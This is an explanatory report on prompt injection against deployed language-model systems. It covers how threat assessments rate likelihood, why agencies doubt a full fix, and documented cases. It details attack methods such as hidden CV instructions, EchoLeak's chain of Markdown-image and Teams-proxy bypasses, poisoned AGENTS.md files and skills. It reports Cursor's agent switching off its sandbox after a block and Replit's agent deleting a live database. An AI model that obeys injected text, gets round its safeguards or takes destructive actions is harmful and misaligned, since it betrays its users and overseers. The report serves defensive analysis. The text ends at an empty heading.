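# Threat assessments of prompt injection in deployed generative AI systems

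## What is prompt injection, and what does a threat assessment of it have to show?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker supplies text that the application will read, such as a chat message, an email, a web page or a job application. The application treats part of that text as an instruction and acts against the intent of the people who built it or use it.

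OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, ranks prompt injection first among the attacks that developers of language-model applications should consider. Yet the public record contains few incidents, meaning events in which someone attacked a deployed system or the system caused harm. To judge whether the ranking and the record conflict, a reader needs to know how the attack works and what "likely" means in a threat assessment.

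### How an application joins its text

A company that wants a chatbot usually adapts a general-purpose model with a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which users normally do not see. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) gives the example of a financial assistant whose system prompt tells it to be helpful and concise. A user asks for a company's net income in one quarter, gets an answer, and then asks about operating cash flow. The software searches a store of documents for those that look relevant and adds them to the model's input alongside the conversation, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's questions, its own earlier answer and the retrieved documents as one body of text, which it then continues.

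Nothing in that text forces the model to treat the developer's words as instructions and the documents only as information. Developers can add labels and markers to help the model distinguish the two, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that any such measure will ever fully solve the problem.

Some language-model applications, called agents, also use tools, for example to send email, run code or query a database. The model's output selects a tool, and the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. Each time this loop repeats, it can bring in more text written by strangers.

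### The CV with hidden text

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, gives an example from recruitment. A developer builds a screening tool with an instruction to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements. The software adds each candidate's CV after that instruction. One candidate hides text in the file, perhaps in white letters on a white page, telling the system to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the application.

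A recruiter who opens the file sees an ordinary CV. The software extracts the words but not their colour, so the model receives the employer's instruction, the candidate's career history and then a second instruction that contradicts the first. If the output follows the second instruction, the candidate gets an interview, and the recruiter sees only a favourable score.

The candidate has stolen no password and has never logged in to the tool. FINRA's *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals*, written for the US brokerage firms that FINRA regulates, also notes that the attack needs no break-in, because the application already has legitimate access to the firm's data and systems. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into using its privileges by someone who lacks them, and David C recommends thinking of prompt injection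 in those terms.

The damage a prompt injection can do depends on what the system is allowed to do. In a system that only scores CVs, it can spoil a shortlist. If the same system is connected to the company's email and personnel records, a hidden instruction might cause exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data to a place the attacker controls. David C describes the worst case as equivalent to giving the attacker direct access to the system's tools. A system's exposure therefore depends on how much untrusted content it reads and the range of actions it can take. Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has put all its chosen safeguards in place.

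### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The CV is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants an instruction in content that the application later reads on someone else's behalf. In direct prompt injection, the attacker personally sends the instruction to the model.

The attack got its name from direct examples. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted several in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, was told to translate a sentence that contained an instruction to produce a different output. GPT-3 followed the instruction in the sentence, even when Goodside's prompt warned that the text might contain such a trick. On 12 September, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone enters database commands where a website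 expects a name. Willison argued that the weakness mattered because companies were already building products by attaching customers' text to a pre-written prompt. In dating the term, David C links to both Willison's post and an account by the company Preamble of the same weakness in GPT-3.

A public case followed that month, when a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. Users wrote posts that mentioned remote work and then gave the bot new instructions. Willison recorded that the bot revealed its original instructions to one user and posted a threat against the president in response to another.

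A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model break its safety rules, for instance by producing dangerous material. It overlaps with direct injection because the user is the attacker in both cases. NIST defines a jailbreak by its aim, as a direct attack meant to get around restrictions on output, and prompt injection by its mechanism, as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. One message can do both if it overrides the system prompt to obtain forbidden content. Asking for forbidden content from a model that has no developer instructions is a jailbreak but not prompt injection. Persuading a shop's chatbot to reveal its system prompt is direct injection, even if it breaks no safety rule.

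Official usage varies. The UK government's *AI Insights*, guidance updated in March 2026, describes prompt injection as an attempt to reach data or functions that the user has no right to, and jailbreaking as a broader effort to defeat a model's ethical constraints. These descriptions are close to NIST's, but the guidance adds that jailbreaking aims at the model's internal workings. That fits poorly with its own examples of role-play and layered requests, which all work through ordinary prompts. Anyone comparing figures from two bodies has to check first whether both are counting the same thing.

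The difference between direct and indirect injection matters more for a threat assessment, because it changes who gets hurt. In direct injection, the attacker is the system's main user, and the attack usually harms the company that runs the system. In indirect injection, the attacker is a third party who only needs to be able to alter something the system will read. NIST notes that in many such cases the person harmed is the user, who has only asked for a summary of a page or an inbox.

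### The parts of a threat assessment

NIST's glossary entry *Threat Assessment/Analysis* defines a threat assessment as a formal judgement of how serious a threat is to an organisation or its information systems, together with an account of what kind of threat it is. The working vocabulary comes from NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which predates prompt injection. A threat is any circumstance or event that could do harm through an information system. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat could exploit. Impact is the magnitude of the harm, and risk is typically a function of impact and likelihood.

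In the recruitment example, the threat is a candidate willing to cheat to get an interview, and the vulnerability is that the tool combines the CV and its instructions in one text. The impact is a bad interview list, or something much worse if the tool has wider powers. Exposure also matters. The guide notes that an organisation with no database management system is not susceptible to SQL injection. Similarly, an employer whose staff read every CV themselves is not susceptible to prompt injection through hidden text.

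Likelihood takes more work. NIST divides it into the chance that someone starts an attack within a stated period and the chance that an attack, once started, does harm. It prescribes no formula for combining them, but in elementary probability the relation for a single attack is:

P(harm) = P(attack starts) × P(harm, given that it starts)

When attacks are almost certain to occur, the guide allows the assessor to consider their frequency too, which can dominate the result. If each hidden instruction has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers copy what works and defenders block what they notice, but the calculation shows why a low success rate per attempt is little reassurance about a system that reads thousands of strangers' documents.

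NIST bases the estimated likelihood of a hostile act on the adversary's intent, capability and targeting (whether they would choose this victim). Its guide mentions historical evidence as a basis for estimating the likelihood of other events, such as accidents and equipment failures. An assessor who follows the guide can therefore rate a hostile threat as likely before anyone has recorded a loss from it.

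*AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, sorts adversaries by motive and means. It says that state-aligned groups tend to have money, skill and strategic aims, while criminals and activists act for profit or ideology. It also warns of insiders. The dishonest job applicant belongs to none of these groups and only needs to know how to change the colour of a font.

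*Prompt Injections* (March 2026), from the Center for Internet Security, a US nonprofit that advises state and local governments, calls the attack "likely an increasing threat" to those governments. It bases this judgement on their widespread adoption of generative AI, the technology's susceptibility, and attackers' intent to target it. These grounds correspond to exposure, vulnerability and intent, and none of them is a count of losses. "Likely" describes the chance that the threat is increasing, which could be true even if the threat is still small.

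### What "likely" means

Intelligence agencies give such words numerical ranges. The American scale comes from *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that binds the US intelligence agencies. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British scale, the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA).

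| US term (ICD 203) | US range | UK term (PHIA yardstick) | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% |
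| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | about 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% |

The British and American scales give nearly the same range for "likely" but differ in the middle. The British "realistic possibility" covers only probabilities below 50%, while the American "roughly even chance" includes probabilities on both sides of 50%. The British scale also has gaps between its ranges. The UK government explains that analysts use words because a bare figure such as 55% would suggest more precision than most intelligence judgements have.

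Confidence describes the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind a likelihood estimate, and British analysts rate it as high, moderate or low. An analyst may think an attack highly likely but have low confidence in that estimate because the evidence is thin. ODNI forbids its analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers do not confuse them. The Center for Internet Security's *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, also separates the two. It calls growing malicious use of generative AI "highly likely" and gives that assessment "moderate confidence" in the next sentence.

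Not every "likely" has a defined probability, however. ICD 203 binds only the US intelligence agencies, and even they seem to apply it loosely. An analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments reports in The Cipher Brief that a tiny percentage of them used the framework. The NCSC, by contrast, applies the yardstick to every judgement it makes. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* states that attackers will "almost certainly" exploit AI systems connected to company data and operations, which means a probability of about 95% or more. It lists direct and indirect prompt injection among four techniques already capable of this. The 95% applies to exploitation by some route, and doesn't measure how often attacks will happen or how much they will cost.

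### Four levels of evidence

Evidence for such judgements comes at four levels, and the recruitment tool can illustrate each of them.

The lowest level is a demonstration, or proof of concept. A researcher shows that the tool is vulnerable by feeding it a doctored CV and getting an approval, without deceiving a real employer. Repeated tests give an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system did what the attacker wanted, but they cannot show how many applicants would try the attack.

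The next level is an attempt in the wild, which is an injected instruction that someone finds in real material, whether or not any system acted on it. An example is hidden text that a recruiter discovers in a genuine application. Attempts are evidence of intent and are relevant to the first half of NIST's likelihood, the chance that an attack starts.

An attack succeeds only if a deployed system does what the attacker wanted, as when the tool approves the applicant because of the hidden text. To confirm a loss, someone must also establish the harm, as when an employer traces a bad appointment to the manipulated score. This is hard because a favourable score looks the same whether or not the candidate earned it.

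Published cases are not sorted in this way. Willison's post about the Twitter bot, now in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms, describes a successful attack whose visible harm was embarrassment. NCSC-IE recounts another successful attack on a live product, in which a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions, with no reported loss beyond the instructions themselves. NCSC-IE also describes EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a crafted email could make the assistant send private information to an attacker's server without the user clicking on anything. The potential harm was far greater than in the other two cases. NCSC-IE groups EchoLeak with other "incidents", but it describes a discovered vulnerability and names no victim, so by that description EchoLeak counts as a demonstration.

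## Why do security agencies say it may never be fully fixed?

The NCSC doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, based on a comparison with SQL injection, the older attack that gave prompt injection its name. Web developers can fix SQL injection, but David C argues that the same fix is impossible for language models, and a few lines of database code show why.

### The cure for SQL injection

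Suppose a shop's website lets staff find orders by typing a customer's surname. A careless developer writes software that pastes whatever they type into a database command. For a customer called Smith, the database receives:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

The quotation marks show the database where the surname begins and ends. Then someone searches for O'Brien:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

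The database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark. It reads the surname as O, tries to parse the remaining letters as part of the command, and returns an error. An attacker types the apostrophe on purpose and follows it with valid SQL, such as a condition that is true of every row, and the database returns every customer's orders.

A parameterised query sends the command and the surname separately:

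`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

`value: O'Brien`

The command's structure is now fixed, and the question mark can only stand for text to compare with the surname column. An apostrophe in that text cannot end the string. If the attacker tries the same trick, the database searches for a customer whose surname is the attacker's entire input and finds no match.

A parameterised query prevents SQL injection without the developer having to recognise attacks. Attackers cannot inject a command through that query, however many people try. A defence that only makes successful attacks rare can still fail if there are enough attempts.

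### What a language model lacks

David C first notes that in both attacks, software treats an attacker's data as an instruction. The same happens in buffer overflows, where oversized input spills into memory that the program uses for something else. But in all these older cases, the machine processes instructions and data differently, and a good fix enforces that difference.

A language model's input consists only of tokens, which are words and word fragments, and the model predicts the next token from all those so far. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) represents this operation as F(p‖d), where p is the developer's prompt, d is the outside data and ‖ means joining them end to end. The formula has no equivalent of the question mark in the database query. A developer can put markers around a CV, but the markers become tokens too, and the model has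 only a learned tendency to treat them as boundaries. David C therefore regards detection, training and marking as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction.

This is also why David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In the textbook case of a confused deputy, a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrites it. Engineers can fix this by making the compiler use the user's own permissions for any file the user names, because the compiler can track which file names came from the user. A language model's output depends on its whole input at once, so when it generates a request to send an email, there is no reliable record of whose sentence prompted the request.

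David C concludes that organisations should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and should not use a language model where they cannot tolerate the residual risk. David C writes in one place that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, but in another that the risk "can't be mitigated". The comparison with databases supports the first claim better than the second, because it rules out one kind of fix but not others.

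### From the 2023 warning to the forecast of breaches

The NCSC's posts of 30 August 2023 did not liken prompt injection to SQL injection, though press coverage can give the impression that the agency once did so and later changed its mind. In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, David C mentioned SQL injection as an attack that engineers understand and now see much less often, and suggested that testing language-model applications might need methods closer to social engineering. Martin R did not mention SQL in *Thinking about the security of AI systems*.

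Others compared prompt injection to SQL injection. The security vendor ThreatDown titled its account *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*, and a news item that Vumetric reposted as *UK's NCSC Warns Against Cybersecurity Attacks on AI* (2023) stated that the two attacks "work the same way". David C wrote the December 2025 post after noticing that many security professionals with a background in web applications made the same assumption.

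Between 2023 and 2025, the NCSC became more confident that prompt injection is an inherent weakness. In 2023 David C reported research suggesting that a model cannot tell an instruction from data, and wrote that prompt injection "may simply be an inherent issue" with the technology. In the post's example, an attacker hides an instruction in the reference field of a payment request. When the customer asks their bank's assistant whether they are spending more this month, the assistant reads the request, follows the instruction and sends the customer's money to the attacker. By 2025 David C treated the weakness as inherent and advised developers to design around it.

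The forecast of breaches came with that later post. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few were protected. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of that period. A decade of such breaches led to safer defaults. David C warns that "a similar wave of breaches may follow" if companies build generative AI into most applications without designing for prompt injection. The NCSC went further in its public announcement, warning that the breaches could exceed those of the 2010s, according to Security on Screen's *Mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches, NCSC warns*.

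Both versions are conditional, and neither corresponds to a numerical probability, because "may" and "could" are not terms on the British probability yardstick. The forecast also relies on the comparison with SQL injection that David C calls dangerous. That is defensible, because companies can repeat an old pattern of careless adoption even when the underlying flaw is different. Pete Luban, a security officer at AttackIQ, makes a similar point in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, saying that developers can learn from the defence against SQL injection even though the same fix does not work for prompt injection. But the wave of SQL injection breaches subsided once developers adopted a fix that already worked. If David C is right about the mechanism, there would be no comparable fix to end a wave of prompt injection breaches.

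### What the developers say

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell agents that read text written by strangers, and none of them promises a complete fix. Two weeks after David C's post, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it was optimistic about reducing the risk. It had trained an automated attacker to look for weaknesses in its browser agent. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, it sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

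OpenAI's reasons differ from the NCSC's. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) attributes the difficulty to deception, because a filter that screens incoming text has to detect a lie, often without the context it needs. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects customers to fool the worker sometimes, so it caps the refunds. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist such tricks better than a person would. Redesigning a model might solve the token problem the NCSC describes and still leave the model open to deception.

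Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google combines a trained model with fixed rules, such as asking the user to confirm an action.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" but aimed for agents that could do valuable work without significant risk from such attacks. By July 2026 the company was more optimistic, and Anthropic's Boris Cherny described Claude Opus 5 as "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

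These companies have a commercial reason to call the problem manageable, which makes their admission that it will persist somewhat more credible. The comparison with scams also suits them, since people don't expect banks to eliminate fraud. But it understates how many targets one attack can reach. A con artist usually has to deceive victims one at a time, whereas Anthropic points out in the Opus 5 system card that a single text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it.

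### Can a model learn the boundary?

The NCSC's premise that a model predicts the next token describes how the model produces text, but does not establish what it can learn. A model that ignored every instruction inside a CV would still be predicting the next token. Because models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, the distinction has to come from training or a change in design, and researchers have tried both.

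*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) treats this separation as a matter of degree. It compares how a model responds to an instruction placed in the data with how it responds to the same instruction placed where instructions belong. Real models fall somewhere between responding the same way in both cases and never following instructions in the data.

*ASIDE* (2025) changes the model itself. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and normally a word gets the same list wherever it came from. ASIDE splits the list into pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees if the token belongs to the data, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The word "approve" in a CV then reaches the model in a different form from "approve" in the employer's instructions. The software applies the rotation, so the candidate cannot fake the difference by typing something.

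This is a counterexample to the idea that a language model cannot have a built-in distinction. But a label only helps if the rest of the model acts on it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examined how models represent who is speaking. The researchers placed passages of ordinary web text inside each of five role tags and trained simple detectors to read the role from the model's internal activity. They found that models do keep a record of the role. When the tag and the writing style disagreed, however, models followed the style, and they gave injected text written like a trusted speaker that speaker's authority.

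Training has a similar weakness because it covers only the attacks that someone thought to include. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents retrained on the larger of two collections of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this partly to the larger collection containing thousands of rewordings of a few tricks.

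The best evidence against the agencies' view is Anthropic's test of Opus 5 as a browser agent, in which attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios with added safeguards and in 11 without them. The Decoder headlined its article on the result *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of future attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Such a test can show that attacks have become rare, but it cannot provide the guarantee that parameterised queries provide against SQL injection.

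### What the impossibility proofs cover

The security writer Bruce Schneier goes further than the NCSC. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), he states that preventing the attack is impossible "in the general case", though defenders are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader objected in a comment that other architectures seem possible. Two sets of proofs from 2026 help to show how far that objection could hold.

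Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider models that process trusted and untrusted text through the same internal representations. They ask how well any detector could tell from a representation which kind of text it came from. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is:

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

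TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical patterns of representations and 1 when the patterns never overlap. A TV of 0.98 gives an error of 1%, and only a TV of exactly 1 gives no error. The initial lists of numbers certainly overlap, since the word "the" is represented the same way in an instruction and in a CV. Pant and colleagues assume that the patterns also overlap in the model's later layers, but whether they do is close to the point in dispute.

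The theorem's standard is also very strict. Two inputs with the same meaning, such as a request in plain text and the same request in encoded form, must lead to exactly the same decisions about tools and refusals. A model would fail if its chance of sending an email differed by one in a billion between the two. The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee but does not establish how large the remaining error must be.

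*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Suppose every prompt has a danger score, and anything below 0.5 is safe. The filter must leave safe prompts alone, so it passes prompts scoring 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If it also treats similar prompts similarly, it must pass a prompt scoring exactly 0.5 unchanged, even though that prompt is not safe. Bhatt and colleagues verified the proof by computer. The proof does not cover filters that reject prompts outright. It also leaves out training, model changes and output checks, which are the defences that developers rely on most.

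Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, offer a less formal argument that I find harder to escape.

A shop's website never needs to treat a surname as an instruction, but an assistant often needs to act on what an email asks. A user who tells it to deal with the plumber's message wants it to confirm a time if the plumber asks for that. Whether a request is legitimate depends on context, so labelling the email as data, however reliably, does not settle which requests the assistant should follow. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden transfer of information looks proper. Tightening the rules to prevent this will also block proper transfers.

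If they are right, the NCSC's conclusion holds for general-purpose agents even if its explanation in terms of tokens is incomplete. The argument is much weaker for a narrow tool, such as software that scores CVs, which does not need to follow any instruction in a CV.

### A boundary outside the model

Pant and colleagues exempt systems in which something other than the model decides whether an action goes ahead. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* describes one such design, Google DeepMind's CaMeL, in which the model proposes actions and a separate program with fixed rules accepts or rejects them. Injected text can change the proposal but not the rules. The NCSC does not object to this approach. Martin R suggested rules around the model in 2023, and David C now recommends them. The NCSC is pessimistic about the model itself, but such rules can make the system as a whole safer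 than the model.

David C groups buffer overflows with SQL injection as flaws that the right mitigation can solve at the root, but Pant and colleagues note that engineers needed roughly three decades and several layers of partial defences to contain buffer overflows. SQL injection may be unusual among security flaws in having a single complete fix, in which case the lack of one for prompt injection is less discouraging.

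Controls outside the model also have drawbacks and gaps. SC Media found no mainstream agent framework that had adopted CaMeL. David C favours a simple rule that would cut a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. The Record notes that the rule's author expected it to "massively limit" what agents can do. Looser rules restrict agents less but leave openings for attackers. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, describes attacks that lists of approved commands made easier because the lists already included the commands the attacker needed. A rule that stops the recruitment tool from sending email would not prevent it from giving a candidate an undeserved high score, because producing scores is the tool's purpose.

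## Which attacks on deployed systems are documented, and what harm did they do?

Most documented attacks on deployed systems are researchers' demonstrations. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) selected 199 public reports of agents that did harm or served an attacker, all first published between January 2025 and October 2026. In 89 of these, researchers attacked a product already on the market, and 76 of the 89 attacks were prompt injections. In 44 of the 76, the agent disclosed data, and in 27 it changed a system without authorisation.

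Another 72 reports describe real harm. Only two of them involved prompt injection, and 62 involved no attacker, as when Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database.

Language models assigned the causes in this count. One of the researchers checked 30 at random and agreed with all of them, but when a model relabelled the 72 harmful cases, it chose the same cause in only 55. The figure of two could therefore be off by a few, but it is unlikely to be far off, because in 66 of the 72 cases the new labels agreed with the originals on whether there was an attacker.

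### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak, the Copilot attack that NCSC-IE lists among its incidents, is the best-documented demonstration. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the email, files and messages they can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that a stranger could steal that material by sending one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack in detail.

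The email is plain text with no attachment, so an ordinary mail filter is unlikely to stop it. It sits in the mailbox until the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot's search returns the email along with internal documents. The model follows the instructions in the email, picks out the most sensitive details in its input and writes them into a web address in its answer. If anything requests that address, the details appear in the log of the attacker's server.

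Microsoft had several safeguards in place. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but the attacker worded the email as a request to its human recipient, and the classifier missed it.

Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its answers, which it writes in a simple formatting language called Markdown. The filter caught links with the address next to the text but missed Markdown's other form, which lists the address separately. The employee still had to click on a link that got through. The attacker removed that step by having the model present the address as the location of an image, because browsers fetch images automatically.

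The last safeguard was a list of approved sites from which Copilot's page could load images. The attacker's server was not on it, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any outside address in a request. The employee's browser asked Teams for the image, and Teams passed the stolen details to the attacker's server. The email also instructed Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, so the employee would at most notice a broken image.

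Only the classifier had to interpret text. The link filter and the list of approved sites were fixed rules outside the model, where the NCSC wants developers to put their defences, but both had gaps. Such gaps are easy to close once found. Microsoft had begun work on the flaw by April 2025 and deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips the second form of link, and embedded images, from external content.

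Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against customers. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* also reported no data breach. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a production system, and their timeline includes no victim. Microsoft's assurance is plausible, but outsiders can't easily check it, because employees would have seen almost nothing and the data would have left through one of Microsoft's own services.

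### Variations on EchoLeak

EchoLeak refined an older attack. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link using invisible characters. The user had to click the link for the attack to work, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. When EchoLeak became public, Willison wrote that the same type of theft had already appeared in a dozen products. Each combined access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out.

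The ShadowLeak attack used the same combination against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. If a user connected the agent to Gmail and asked for a report, hidden instructions in an email could make it find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) states that the researchers reported success in every repeated test. The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's browser, so an employer monitoring its own network might have found no trace of a theft. OpenAI was told of the flaw in June 2025 and fixed it in early August, and no victims are known.

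In December 2025, the security company Noma disclosed GeminiJack, a vulnerability in Google's Gemini Enterprise. An attacker could share a document, calendar invitation or email containing instructions, and an employee's ordinary search would bring it into the model's input. As in EchoLeak, the data was sent out in the address of an image. Google responded by changing how the product retrieves documents. Here too, there is no known victim.

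*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at the Dutch bank Bunq in which the testers sent a customer €0.02 with an instruction in the description field. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and showed the customer a tailored phishing message. The test closely resembles the NCSC's invented example of an instruction hidden in a payment request, except that the assistant in that example sent the money itself, whereas the Bunq customer still had to fall for the message. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, which sells protection for agents and did the testing with Bunq's cooperation.

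Morris II, a self-replicating prompt injection worm, has been demonstrated in a laboratory but has caused no known outbreak. Researchers wrote an email that made an AI email assistant disclose private data and copy the malicious text into its outgoing messages, where other assistants would read it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, such a worm needs each assistant to store the email, retrieve it later and reuse enough of it in new mail to preserve the instruction. An assistant that cannot send mail without approval would interrupt the spread.

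### Coding agents and browsers

Coding agents are attractive targets because they run commands, often on machines that hold passwords and access keys. They account for 67 of the 199 reports that Wang and colleagues kept, more than any other type of agent. Twenty-seven of those 67 reports involve instructions from an untrusted source.

Attackers usually plant instructions in places where strangers can write. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes an attack through a public bug report on GitHub, where many developers store their code. When a developer asks an agent to investigate the report, instructions in it lead the agent to disclose material from the developer's repositories. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) recounts a 2025 case in which a hidden instruction in a proposed code change made GitLab's assistant send private source code to the attacker.

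Researchers found more ways to attack coding agents in the summer of 2026. In June, Tenet Security demonstrated an attack that could make coding agents run an attacker's code (Muncaster, *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, 2026). In July, Mozilla's 0DIN programme showed that a repository could look clean and still expose Claude Code to injection (eWeek, *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*, 2026). Later that month, Underhill described how hidden text in Microsoft's development platform could lead an agent to sensitive data through the developer's permissions (*Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, 2026).

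A flaw in the coding tool Cursor shows how weak human approval can be as a safeguard. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a web page, built by the company Forever Security, with a harmless-looking setup button and a command hidden behind it. Cursor's agent read the command and asked the developer for permission to run it, which the developer could give with one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox, a restricted environment for running code, blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The command only opened a calculator, and the attack did not always work. Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October 2026, three weeks after Forever Security reported it.

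The same article covers flaws in the browsers built into Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. These are ordinary software vulnerabilities that let a local file read the rest of the disk without any prompt injection.

Standalone browser agents have a similar record. Of the 17 browser-agent reports in the collection by Wang and colleagues, 12 involve untrusted instructions. *SoK* (2026) cites two of the better-known demonstrations. Brave reported in October 2025 on injections that a person viewing the page cannot see, and NeuralTrust reported that text resembling a web address worked as an instruction in OpenAI's Atlas browser.

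### Attempts on real targets

In July 2025 an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, contained an attacker's instruction for the agent to wipe local files and cloud resources. *LogJack* (2026) lists the cloud targets as stored data, virtual servers and user accounts. The attacker had used a credential with excessive permissions to add the instruction to the source code, and Amazon's build system automatically included it in version 1.84.0 of the extension for the VS Code editor.

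Amazon determined that a syntax error had prevented the malicious code from running. The company revoked the credential, removed the instruction and released version 1.85.0. Users had received the altered extension, but none is known to have lost anything.

The case counts as prompt injection but is little evidence of whether models can distinguish instructions from data, because the text arrived inside Amazon's own software, in the position of a trusted instruction. The failure was in the control over who could change the code, and someone who can alter an official release can usually add ordinary malware as well.

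Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Forever Security found an attempted prompt injection on a customer's computer. Someone had planted a file named AGENTS.md, the name developers use for standing instructions to coding agents. The text looked like dull engineering guidelines but was meant to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a text file. Forever's monitoring software stopped the installation, and nobody knows how the file got there.

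In Forever's own tests, Codex ran the malware in more than 90% of attempts. A different file, written by the researchers, led Claude Code to redirect its traffic to their server about half the time, which let them take over the user's account. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents are supposed to obey such files. The only account of the planted file comes from the company whose product caught it. That account is still good evidence of intent, because the package belonged to a malicious campaign that others had already documented.

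Attackers can also target agents through extensions known as skills. A study cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* examined 98,380 skills in two public registries and confirmed that 157 were malicious, including some built to hijack agents. The registries' operators removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

### Hidden text in court filings

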